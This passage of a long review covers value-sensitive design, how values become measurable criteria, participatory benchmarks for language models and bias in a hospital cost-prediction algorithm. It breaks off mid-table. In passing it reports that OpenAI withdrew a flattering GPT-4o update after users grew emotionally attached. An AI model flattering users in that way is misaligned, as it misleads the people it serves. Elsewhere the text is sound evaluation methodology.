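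The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises Van de Poel's diagram for leaving out conceptualisation, which would make a fourth level. Someone who defines welfare as the chance to behave naturally will want room for hens to dustbathe. Someone who defines it as how the animal feels might measure stress and approve a cage where the hens are calm but never scratch the ground. An audience member at the lecture asked whether anyone who cared about hens should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed this was an important moral question but said his approach didn't cover it. An evaluator who draws up a hierarchy for a hiring screener likewise assumes there will be a screener, which a later section examines.

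Van de Poel also suggests using the hierarchy to find where people disagree. A farmer and an animal-rights campaigner may both want nests for hens but disagree about what welfare is, in which case they don't need to settle the definition. If they agree that hens need space but disagree about how much, a study of hens will probably help them more than philosophical argument.

### From a concept to a measurement

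A requirement is of little use without a way to measure it. A henhouse inspector, for example, has to know whether the space under a feeding trough counts as floor. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should learn measurement from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy. They adapt a four-level framework and illustrate it using the example of text that demeans social groups.

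- The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition tied to things that somebody can observe. An evaluator might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and disabled people) and a definition that includes threats to people's "sense of security or dignity". She then lists patterns of language that fit the definition, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and decides to count each one.
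- The instruments are the means of counting, including the people who label the outputs, their written guidelines and the rule for combining the counts.
- The measurements are the resulting numbers.

In this example, an output's score is the sum of its counts, so an output with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease scores 3. This scoring counts every pattern as equally demeaning, which members of the three groups might dispute.

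Separating the definition from the instruments lets more people take part. Most people can't review a classifier's code, but they can read a list of patterns and object to it. For instance, disabled people might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". An engineer auditing the instruments would probably miss that omission, but might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

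Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from a vague definition to a measurement instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If half thought it was and half didn't, the score would combine answers to two different questions.

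A measurement gives an amount, but not the limit of what is acceptable. A score of 3 would be shocking in a letter to a benefit applicant and unremarkable in a summary of a novel about racism. The requirements in a values hierarchy include such limits, and somebody has to justify each one by appealing to a norm. An evaluator needs the hierarchy to set the limits and the measurement framework to check whether the system stays within them.

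### Numbers, practices and documents

Some values are hard to express as numbers. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks each value into criteria, and each criterion into "manifestations" that an assessor can look for. The criteria are closer to norms in Van de Poel's sense, and assessors mostly check the manifestations. A manifestation can be a quantity, such as an error rate, a practice, such as disguising personal data, or a "signifier", which is a document or other sign that shows people how they can use the system.

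For privacy, Yurrita and colleagues list six criteria: consent, data protection, control over how others use the data, and the rights to see, correct and erase it. Manifestations of these criteria include a written declaration of consent, a statement of how long the operator keeps the data, and a form for objecting. An evaluator can check all of these, even though none is a number. She should also test the form by submitting it, because an operator can publish a form and ignore the objections.

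They arrange the values in a circle, so that neighbours share a motive and opposites tend to conflict. Privacy is next to security and across from explainability. Their running example is software that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance, using data that includes family medical history. Privacy and explainability might conflict there, since a full explanation of a refusal could reveal a relative's illness.

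Yurrita and colleagues list several measures of fairness in their framework but leave users to set the thresholds. They point out that a system with equal error rates for every group may still be unfair if those rates are too high. A later section describes how Amsterdam chose among such measures. The framework's values come mainly from published AI ethics principles, and its five-step workflow brings in stakeholders at step four, after the team has chosen the values, criteria and manifestations. Stakeholders can still negotiate conflicts between criteria, but an evaluator who wants affected people to choose the values should involve them from the beginning.

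Engineers also have a formal standard for this work. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7000 in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. "Value-based engineering", the method that puts the standard into practice, has three stages:

1. The team describes the system, its setting and its stakeholders, and checks how much control it will have over its partners.
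2. The team looks for affected values from the perspectives of utilitarianism, virtue ethics, duty ethics (which concerns principles that the system might violate) and the local culture, then groups the results by value and ranks them.
3. The team turns each group into "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational, and uses risk analysis to derive detailed system requirements from them. Riskier systems get a fuller analysis.

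The team keeps a register of values, so an outsider can trace a requirement to the concern behind it. Under value-based engineering, organisations should also consider abandoning a system if they can't resolve its ethical problems, which partly answers the question about battery cages.

Using several moral theories partly answers critics who want value sensitive design (VSD) to commit to one. In a doctoral dissertation, Bednar found that utilitarianism produced many ideas about values, virtue ethics added character traits, and duty ethics confirmed important values, especially social ones. Together they produced a wider set of values than the technology roadmap that participants had drawn up beforehand. This is good evidence that the method broadens a team's thinking, but a longer list of values doesn't guarantee a better product. IEEE 7000 is also a process standard, so a company can follow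 it faithfully and still build a system that treats people badly.

### An invented benefits chatbot

Suppose a welfare office wants a chatbot to explain its decisions to applicants. The evaluator could combine the hierarchy with the levels of measurement like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Dignity |
| Definition | The office treats applicants as people to whom it owes reasons and a reply |
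| Norm | A refused applicant can learn why and reach a person |
| Criterion for reasons | In at least 95 of 100 test refusals, the chatbot states the true ground |
| Criterion for contact | A person answers every request within two days |
| Instruments | Two caseworkers compare the chatbot's answers with the case files, and a clerk times the replies |
| Measurements | 95 of 100 correct; longest wait 46 hours |

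Even these criteria need more detail before anyone can apply them. "You did not meet the conditions" is true of almost every refusal, so the caseworkers should accept an answer only if it identifies the rule and the fact that led to the decision. The evaluator also has to decide whether weekends count towards the two days, and should specify that an automatic acknowledgement does not count as an answer.

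The figure of 95 is a moral choice. If the office refuses 20,000 people a year, a 5% error rate gives 1,000 of them a wrong explanation, and they may appeal on the wrong grounds. Chance also affects the test result. In a random sample of 100 refusals, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would pass about once in 17 attempts, and one right exactly 95% of the time would fail 38% of the time. The evaluator can reduce both errors by testing more cases, and she shouldn't let the vendor repeat the test until the chatbot passes.

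The chatbot in the table meets both criteria. Suppose, however, that 94 of the test refusals involve people writing in English and six involve people writing in other languages. The chatbot could be right about all 94 and only one of the six, which still makes 95. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, provide a precise way to describe this failure. They divide unfairness into a benefit or harm, morally arbitrary factors that shouldn't affect who gets it, and morally decisive factors that may. A system is fair in their sense if, for any two groups *s* and *s′* and any level *d* of the decisive factors,

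*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s′*, *d*)

where *F* is the distribution of the benefit *b*. Here the benefit is a true explanation, and an applicant's language is arbitrary. Whether she has proved her identity is decisive, because the office shouldn't discuss her case with a stranger. Among people who have proved theirs, English speakers get a true explanation every time and the others get one 17% of the time. Six cases are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but they are a good reason to test more.

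The office could fix the language problem and still fail to respect dignity. The person who answers within two days might have no power to change anything and just read out the chatbot's explanation. The chatbot might give the true reason in words that imply the applicant is a liar. It might also pass the test by accurately explaining a rule that is itself degrading, such as one that refuses a disability payment to a man because he hasn't sent in this year's proof that his leg is still missing.

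A system can also fail a criterion while respecting the value it is meant to measure. A caseworker might take three days to reply because she has read the whole file and found a mistake that hurt the applicant's case. Most applicants would probably prefer that to a quick apology, even though she would fail a criterion based on response time.

Wallach and colleagues suggest checks that can reveal such gaps. One is hypothesis validity, or whether the measurements fit something already known about the concept. If the evaluator has good reason to believe that people who feel humiliated complain more, offices that score well on the criteria should receive fewer complaints of humiliation. If they don't, the criteria or the instruments need work. Another is consequential validity, which concerns the effects of measuring. For example, staff who know that a clerk is timing them may send a short, useless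 reply to stop the clock. The evaluator can also ask applicants whether anything in their dealings with the office made them feel small, and take their answers seriously without scoring them. In some projects, the people affected write the scoring guidelines themselves, as the next section describes.

### How often projects get as far as a test

For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched academic databases and a website on value sensitive design (VSD) for work published between 1996 and 2016. They found 229 publications and could read 219. Of these, 106 didn't carry out any of VSD's conceptual, empirical or technical investigations. Another 63 only worked out what particular values mean, 22 contributed to individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to VSD. The remaining 17 used all three kinds of investigation to develop a technology.

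Of these 17 projects, seven went from conceptual work to technical work and then checked the values empirically. The other ten ended with the technical investigation. Only four projects reported any iteration, none of them among the seven, so a reader can't tell whether an unfavourable result would have changed the technology. Seven of the 17 recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured and reproducible method, value dams and flows, to deal with conflicts.

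These counts need some caution because many of the 219 publications were never meant to produce a technology, and a short conference paper may leave out iterations that did happen. The review also misses companies that use VSD without publishing. Still, more recent reviews describe similar gaps. Iteration was also rare in the AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, and *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (2025), another systematic review, still lists putting ethical values into practice in software design among the field's needs.

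Practical toolkits haven't closed the gap between values and criteria that can be checked. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) narrowed more than 60 toolkits to 21 that served technical staff and didn't focus on regulation. Only six of the 21 showed signs of recent use. Sadek and colleagues add that researchers have done very little to check whether such toolkits put their underlying theories into practice.

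Van de Poel knows of few good examples in which a team handled several values throughout a design and someone then evaluated the result systematically. He also thinks there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. The benefits chatbot shows why this is difficult, since the evaluator can confirm that it meets every criterion and still not know whether she chose the right criteria.

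### The criticism that the method runs from the top down

Deriving criteria from values makes it easy to overlook effects that nobody intended. The welfare office may want its chatbot to spare applicants a long wait on the phone. If landlords then start asking tenants for the chatbot's explanation before renewing a lease, a test based on the office's own idea of dignity will probably miss this effect. Anders Albrechtslund made a broader version of this criticism in 2007, arguing that use, not design, determines which values a technology realises. Van de Poel concedes that designers can't fully control the outcome, but replies that their choices still make some uses possible and rule out others.

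In *Separating facts and evaluation*, Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) object to top-down lists of AI ethics principles because they offer little guidance in particular cases. An opaque model, for example, may be harmless for choosing advertisements but unacceptable in banking. Lessons from detailed studies of single products, on the other hand, are hard to apply elsewhere. Jenkins and colleagues therefore start between these extremes, with the goals and values of a field such as medicine, law or journalism. The evaluator first establishes facts about the system's data, algorithms and use, then judges how they affect those goals.

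A welfare lawyer could explain that applicants need the reasons for a refusal early enough to appeal, which gives the evaluator a better basis for limiting the chatbot's reply time than the word "dignity" does. People who disagree about dignity can also agree on how long the replies took. But a field's goals may themselves be flawed. If a welfare office judges its managers by how much they cut spending, an evaluator who adopts the office's goals will judge the chatbot by the wrong standard.

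Defenders of VSD reply that its investigations are iterative, and Kozlovski notes that researchers may repeat them when new data arrive. In *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology*, a recent VSD project, the conceptual work only begins to translate values into norms and requirements. Empirical work then refines them, and technical work includes evaluating the product. The values hierarchy is consistent with this reply, because an evaluator can also build it upwards from what she finds.

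This is a good defence of the method but a weaker one of how researchers use it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, say that researchers may carry out the investigations one after another, in parallel or iteratively. A team that goes through them only once therefore breaks no rule, and Winkler and Spiekermann's figures suggest that most teams do this. A repeat investigation can also come too late, for example when a welfare office must approve a chatbot before it can hold another round of interviews. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), who study government systems for sharing data, argue that VSD has limits as a justification for binding decisions that officials must make before deployment.

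An evaluator can make a second round more likely by including it in the budget and the contract. She might interview 20 refused applicants a month after launch, and mention her criteria only after they have described what happened to them. If several say that the person who replied could only repeat the chatbot's answer, she can change the criterion to require a reply from someone with the power to reopen the case. An office could abuse revisions to drop a criterion it failed, so she should publish the results under both the old and new criteria and record who asked for the change.

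## Building tests of language models with the people they affect

The benefits chatbot in the previous section has a single purpose, so an evaluator can work out what dignity requires of it. But the language model inside it might also be used to explain a refusal letter to one person, debug a student's code and tell a pregnant woman whether she can eat mangoes. Nobody can list what all of the model's users value, so the evaluator has to choose a setting and test the model there. Researchers have recently tried several ways of involving the people in that setting, and have given them very different amounts of say in the tests.

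### Health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam

Many medical benchmarks for language models consist of exam questions, which tend to leave out the patient's relatives, money and doubts. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, wanted questions that Indian chatbot users would really ask. Their benchmark is called Samiksha, a word of Sanskrit origin for careful analysis. Microsoft Research India built it between June and August 2025 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and Karya, which offers paid data work to people with few other opportunities. They worked in three stages:

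1. Researchers interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which had already launched chatbots. From the interviews they drew eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and a list of what makes an answer good.
2. Fifteen data workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions on those topics. Karya's staff reviewed the questions and asked for revisions.
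3. Three models answered every question: Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs, and recorded voice notes to explain their choices.

One woman had given birth by caesarean six years earlier. Everyone was telling her it was time for another child, and she asked whether she could have a vaginal birth this time. Another person asked whether to believe the older women at home or the hospital doctors about breastfeeding straight after birth. An exam writer would probably leave out the family, even though the family is part of the problem.

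Hamna and colleagues chose not to write model answers, because experts' time is expensive and many of the questions have no single correct answer. The data workers therefore had to judge whether an answer seemed true, which they said was hard. Samiksha gives good evidence of whether people find an answer clear and useful, but a clinician still needs to check whether it is safe.

Two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People and both models ranked Llama last. People preferred Qwen3 overall, as did Sarvam-M, which was also judging its own answers, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. A health charity could therefore have chosen a different chatbot depending on who judged the test.

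The correlation may be low partly because the models gave nearly every answer top marks, which left little variation to compare with people's ratings. People may also disagree with one another, so an evaluator should have two people rate the same answers before attributing the whole gap to the models. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might do better, but evaluators would have to test that in each language.

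The health organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details and to take account of a person's family, but neither became a criterion. Samiksha tests one reply to one message, so a model that sensibly asked the woman about her first birth could lose marks for an incomplete answer.

Data workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation. At that rate the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100, before training and supervision. The organisations received nothing. All 15 question writers were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had gone to university. They probably had less in common with the rural and low-income people the organisations serve than the word "community" suggests.

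### Rubrics for canes, drums and boats

Samiksha's data workers scored the answers but had little control over the criteria. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did roughly the opposite by asking participants to help define what makes a picture "culturally appropriate". They used the previous section's separation between defining a concept and measuring it.

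The 27 participants were ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Members of the research team who belonged to these groups chose two objects for each. The objects for blind or partially sighted participants were a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. Those for Tamil Nadu were a drum called the mridangam and a board game called pallanguzhi. Those for Kerala were the white and gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

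In hour-long online workshops, participants considered 10 or 16 pictures of each object, some photographs and the rest made by AI. Blind participants worked from descriptions. Everyone said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, explained why, and then listed the features that mattered most. Researchers turned the answers into five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object. A guide cane, for example, must be long and straight, have white sections and a tip, and not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

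For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write criteria. Its list for the Kasavu saree was close to the participants', but it required a braille notetaker to "include a display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences that could not be inferred from reference photographs. Real notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because it fits their campaign for more public money for accessible technology.

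For the final test, researchers generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. A member of the team who had run the workshops then applied the criteria by hand, and GPT-4o applied them separately. Participants did not score the pictures. A picture passed only if it met every criterion. The last column of the table is calculated from the first column of figures.

| Object | Pictures the researcher passed | Agreement between GPT-4o and the researcher | Agreement if a judge failed every picture |
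|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 78 to 88% agreement with the researcher is weak evidence that it can judge the pictures, because most of them were bad. Failing every picture would have matched or beaten GPT-4o's agreement on five of the six objects. GPT-4o passed 17% of the boats, although the researcher passed none, and it recognised only 22% of the acceptable pallanguzhi boards.

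Its performance also varied widely between criteria. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% on whether the braille was valid. An evaluator could let a model check colours and have people check the rest. This would cost more but would protect the features participants cared about.

The criteria themselves did better. A researcher's judgments using them matched the majority of participants for more than 80% of the workshop pictures. The test was rather easy because researchers had written the criteria from opinions about those same pictures, but participants had disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures.

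Researchers left out anything participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this may reproduce the dominant view within a group. In Britain, red bands on a white cane usually mean the user is deaf as well as blind, so a majority of blind participants might not be the right people to settle the question.

Participants in the UK received £75, and those in India received 500 rupees (about £4.50). Prices are lower in India, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

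### Students who judge their own conversations

A fixed set of questions can't cover everything people need from a language model. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people report on their own use of ChatGPT. Users describe the conversation, its purpose and how it went, add a link to the transcript, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They can delete their reports at any time.

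In a two-week trial, 26 students at an American university used ChatGPT as usual and reported conversations they thought worth reflecting on. They sent 206 reports, of which 194 had working links. Two researchers reviewed the reports without using a model to score anything. They read each student's comments before the transcript, and counted a failure only if the comments or score showed that the student hadn't achieved the goal. They classified the failures independently, then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

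The average satisfaction score was 4.19, yet 45 of the 194 conversations failed. Some of these failures don't show up in the star ratings because people can be fairly pleased with a tool even when it fails. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4 and mentioned that about 10% of the information was wrong.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, while those without failed 12% of the time. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of enthusiasm may be mistaking people who are struggling to get a clear answer for enthusiastic users. The follow-ups didn't necessarily cause the failures, since people write again when the first reply is bad, and difficult tasks tend to lead to both follow-ups and failures.

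Students chose the tasks and decided whether they had succeeded, but researchers designed the form and the categories of failure. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this and say future users should help design the form. The failure rate covers only the conversations students chose to report, so the rate for all their conversations could be higher or lower. MonitrLLM is also a poor way to compare models. If students learn to trust a new model and give it harder work, it could fail more often than the old one despite being better.

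The trial was cheap, partly because the 26 students were paid through a raffle for six $50 gift cards, in which at least 20 of them won nothing.

### Learning from reports of harm

The students in the trial had agreed to take part in a study. The open reporting discussed earlier, which Dai and colleagues call "aggregated individual reporting", would run permanently, and the people who complain would decide which problems to raise. An administrator would combine the reports and act if a pattern appeared. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a charity.

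*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies doctors' comments on software that drafts their notes from conversations with patients. Over 16 months, 470 doctors in a large American hospital system used the software for 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments. The researchers used software to group similar comments, removed those unrelated to safety, and labelled the remaining groups themselves. GPT-4o also labelled the groups, and the researchers thought it summarised them reasonably well, though they gave no rate of agreement.

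Of the 390 comments that remained, 72 concerned medication, including misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a lot. A single doctor sent 151 of the 467 comments, while 415 doctors sent none. A busy doctor may correct an error without commenting on it, so the comments show that dangerous mistakes happen, but not how often.

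Reports can still show that one group suffers more than its share of harm, given an assumption about who reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports, *q*, with its share of everyone the system affects, *p*. The two are related like this:

*q* / *p* = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number. If disabled people make up 20% of a chatbot's users and send 35% of the reports, *q*/*p* is 35/20, or 1.75. If the evaluator is confident that they report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means they suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. If they might report 1.75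 times as readily, the same figures don't show that they suffer harm more often than average.

Checking after every new report makes a false alarm more likely. Dai and colleagues therefore use a test that limits the overall probability of a false alarm, however long the administrator keeps checking, and corrects for the number of groups. In trials on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the original data. The method requires the administrator to know *p*. A bank knows who applied for its mortgages, but a charity that collects complaints about ChatGPT has only a rough idea of who uses it.

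Where nobody has set up a reporting system, public posts can partly substitute for one. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the source of the earlier finding on therapy and companionship, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. The researchers also designed a monitor that flags a topic when its share of the forum rises sharply. When run on the old posts, it detected the growth in emotional attachment by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. The researchers already knew what had happened when they designed the monitor, so the next unexpected problem will be a better test of it.

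The posts also differed from usage statistics. In one industry study, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. But in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about it on the forum involved emotional attachment or support. Distressed people post more than contented ones, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how common such attachment is. But it suggests that a rare use can matter a great deal to the people involved.

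None of these projects tested the same models on a standard benchmark to see whether the conclusions changed. Hamna and colleagues could do this with fairly little work, because a translated set of Indian medical exam questions already exists. If Qwen3 came first on that set too, the new questions would not have changed the choice of model, though they might still reveal different faults.

### A culturally responsive audit of existing benchmarks

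Some indirect evidence suggests that a benchmark's cultural content can change how models rank. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) cites research on a multilingual knowledge test in which model rankings changed when researchers looked only at the culturally sensitive questions. The paper itself applies culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition from fields such as education that examines whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents.

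They audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, and a sample of 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In SimpleQA, 117 questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and they traced all of them to one contributor. A count of questions by country would therefore make SimpleQA seem to cover Colombia unusually well. In the Arena sample, 76.3% of the conversations were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

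Zahra and colleagues propose six principles:

- Context primacy means taking the criteria from the places and communities where people will use the system.
- Epistemological pluralism means recognising several kinds of knowledge, including oral tradition and disputed history. Designers who accept only one written answer should say so.
- Stakeholder participation means that affected communities help to define the criteria.
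- Transparent documentation means publishing how the designers chose the topics, languages, sources, correct answers and raters.
- Consequential validity, as in the previous section, concerns the effects of using the scores.
- Longitudinal and situated assessment means testing a system where people use it, and continuing to test it over time.

The principles are sensible, and an evaluator could use them as a checklist, although they don't specify how much participation or documentation is enough. The audit's scoring is much less convincing. Zahra and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, with higher scores for greater cultural narrowness. SimpleQA averaged 1.78, and 50 questions they wrote for comparison averaged 0.64.

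Nearly all of that gap comes from one dimension, reliance on English written sources. Every SimpleQA question received 1 point on it, and every question in their own set received 0. Without that dimension, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64. Their abstract states that every SimpleQA question requires checking English archives, but a score of 1 in their rubric means that alternatives exist. On two other dimensions, two human raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

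The researchers, two from Bangladesh and one from Taiwan, wrote the rubric and the comparison questions themselves, so the audit doesn't meet its own principle of participation. The counts of Colombian questions and English conversations are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the rubric.

### Taking part when the model is out of reach

The people of Kerala have no realistic way to help design a model that a distant company sells to the whole world. Harini Suresh and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in 2024. As Johnson and colleagues summarise it, communities can still take part at the "surface layer", which covers one context and the people with a stake in it. For pictures of Kerala's culture, those people are the residents of Kerala.

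A health charity that can't retrain Qwen3 can still decide whether to use it, write its instructions, and send certain questions to a nurse. Patients can help with all of these decisions. They are also better able to judge a chatbot for pregnant women in one district than to say what a model meant for everyone should value.

Working at this level can't make up for what the underlying model lacks. None of the five image models drew an acceptable Chundan Vallam in 50 attempts, so choosing between them wouldn't help a museum in Kerala. The supplier can also replace the model after a community has tested it.

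There are thousands of communities, and few can run workshops for every object or topic. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people a list of criteria written by a model, and holding full workshops only if the list is badly wrong. This would save time, but people may stay close to whatever they see first. When Samiksha's organisers gave data workers an example question about snakebites, several workers wrote questions about rat bites.

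### Participation as free labour and as cover

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Mona Sloane and colleagues, 2022) and *Power to the People?* (Abeba Birhane and colleagues, 2022) warn that participation can become free labour, or a cover for an organisation that does not intend to share power. The projects in this section give the first worry some support. Five health organisations advised on Samiksha without pay, and most of the students who tested MonitrLLM won nothing.

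Hamna and colleagues reply that the organisations were willing to help but short of time, so the researchers asked for only a few hours. They intend to pay organisations when the project grows. Short consultations are easier on participants but leave most decisions to the researchers. Johnson and colleagues call their own workshops consultation rather than full collaboration, and accept that such work can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little.

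Fair pay addresses the complaint about labour, but not the complaint that companies use participation as cover. A company can pay a panel well, ignore its findings and still mention the panel in a press release. Microsoft employs some of the researchers behind both Samiksha and the image rubrics, and it also sells AI products. Participants have good reason to ask whether those products will ever have to pass the tests they help build, though Microsoft's dual role isn't evidence of bad faith.

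In the paper discussed earlier, sarin and Bao extend the criticism to public voting platforms and to red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. They object that a volunteer can rank two answers but can't say that a machine shouldn't be answering. This objection applies directly to Chatbot Arena, and also to part of Samiksha, where data workers could choose answer A, answer B or "not sure". Red-teaming also tends to happen before launch, with people the company has selected.

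A red team can find a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone, and public votes make it harder for a company to rely on its own claims. But both are forms of quality control, and companies should describe them that way unless the participants can affect what the company does.

Participants can protect themselves by asking for written terms before they start. The terms should specify which decision the participants might influence, who will make it and when. They should also specify who owns the results and whether participants may publish them if the company does nothing.

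### Small samples and fixed questions

Eight people can't represent Kerala's population of more than 30 million, and Johnson and colleagues don't claim that they do. They treat each participant as an expert on their own experience.

Whether there are too few participants depends on the claim. One blind person can point out that a braille notetaker doesn't need a screen, but eight people are far too few to estimate how many Keralites would object to a picture. They could also miss an objection altogether. If 10% of a population holds a view, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that a random sample of eight includes nobody who holds it. With 30 people, the chance falls to about 4%. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so the risk could be higher.

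Another objection is that community benchmarks share the weaknesses of other benchmarks. Samiksha has fixed questions, scores and a ranking, so a company could train its model to do well on them. Keeping some questions secret and replacing others each year would help. Defenders can also reply that a charity has to choose a model somehow, and that questions from people like its patients are a better basis than an exam for doctors.

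But Samiksha's interviews found that workers at one health organisation hardly used the chatbot it had built for them, because they preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. No score could have shown this, and the model that did best of the three on the 810 questions might go unused for the same reason. An evaluator who builds a community benchmark should therefore publish the interviews alongside the ranking and give people a way to raise problems that the criteria don't cover.

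### Evidence that participation changed something

None of these projects documents a developer changing a model because of what participants said. The clearest case of public complaints changing a model is still OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, and nobody had organised those complaints.

Dai and colleagues describe several organised efforts with mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never confirmed any changes. FairFare, which pools data on drivers' pay from ride-hailing apps, helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes individual complaints to banks,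 which have to reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at the complaints together.

Evaluators can more easily detect whether participation influenced a decision if they record the plan beforehand. For example, a charity might write down in March that it intends to use Sarvam-M and why. If it switches to Qwen3 in June and cites the data workers' ratings, their participation has changed its decision. Finding out whether the switch helped patients would take another study.

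Changes to a model are harder to attribute to the workshops, because models improve anyway. The evaluator would need to test the old and new versions on examples the developer hasn't seen, including some objects that no participant had mentioned. If pictures of the Chundan Vallam improve no more than pictures of other regional boats, general progress is the more likely explanation. If they improve much more, and the developer's release notes cite the workshops, the participants can reasonably take some credit.

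## Checking a system's purpose, its burdens and who can contest it

Tests written with the people a system affects can establish how well it does its job. An evaluator concerned with justice also has to ask whether the job is worth doing, who suffers from its mistakes, and what a person can do about a wrong decision. These questions matter most when an institution uses software to decide who gets help or who comes under suspicion.

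### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

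At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software didn't use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that expensive patients are the ones who need help. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to a clinic, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

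The scores predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A manufacturer could have improved its ranking without identifying more of the sickest patients.

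The study's best-known figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't retrain the software. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

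They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
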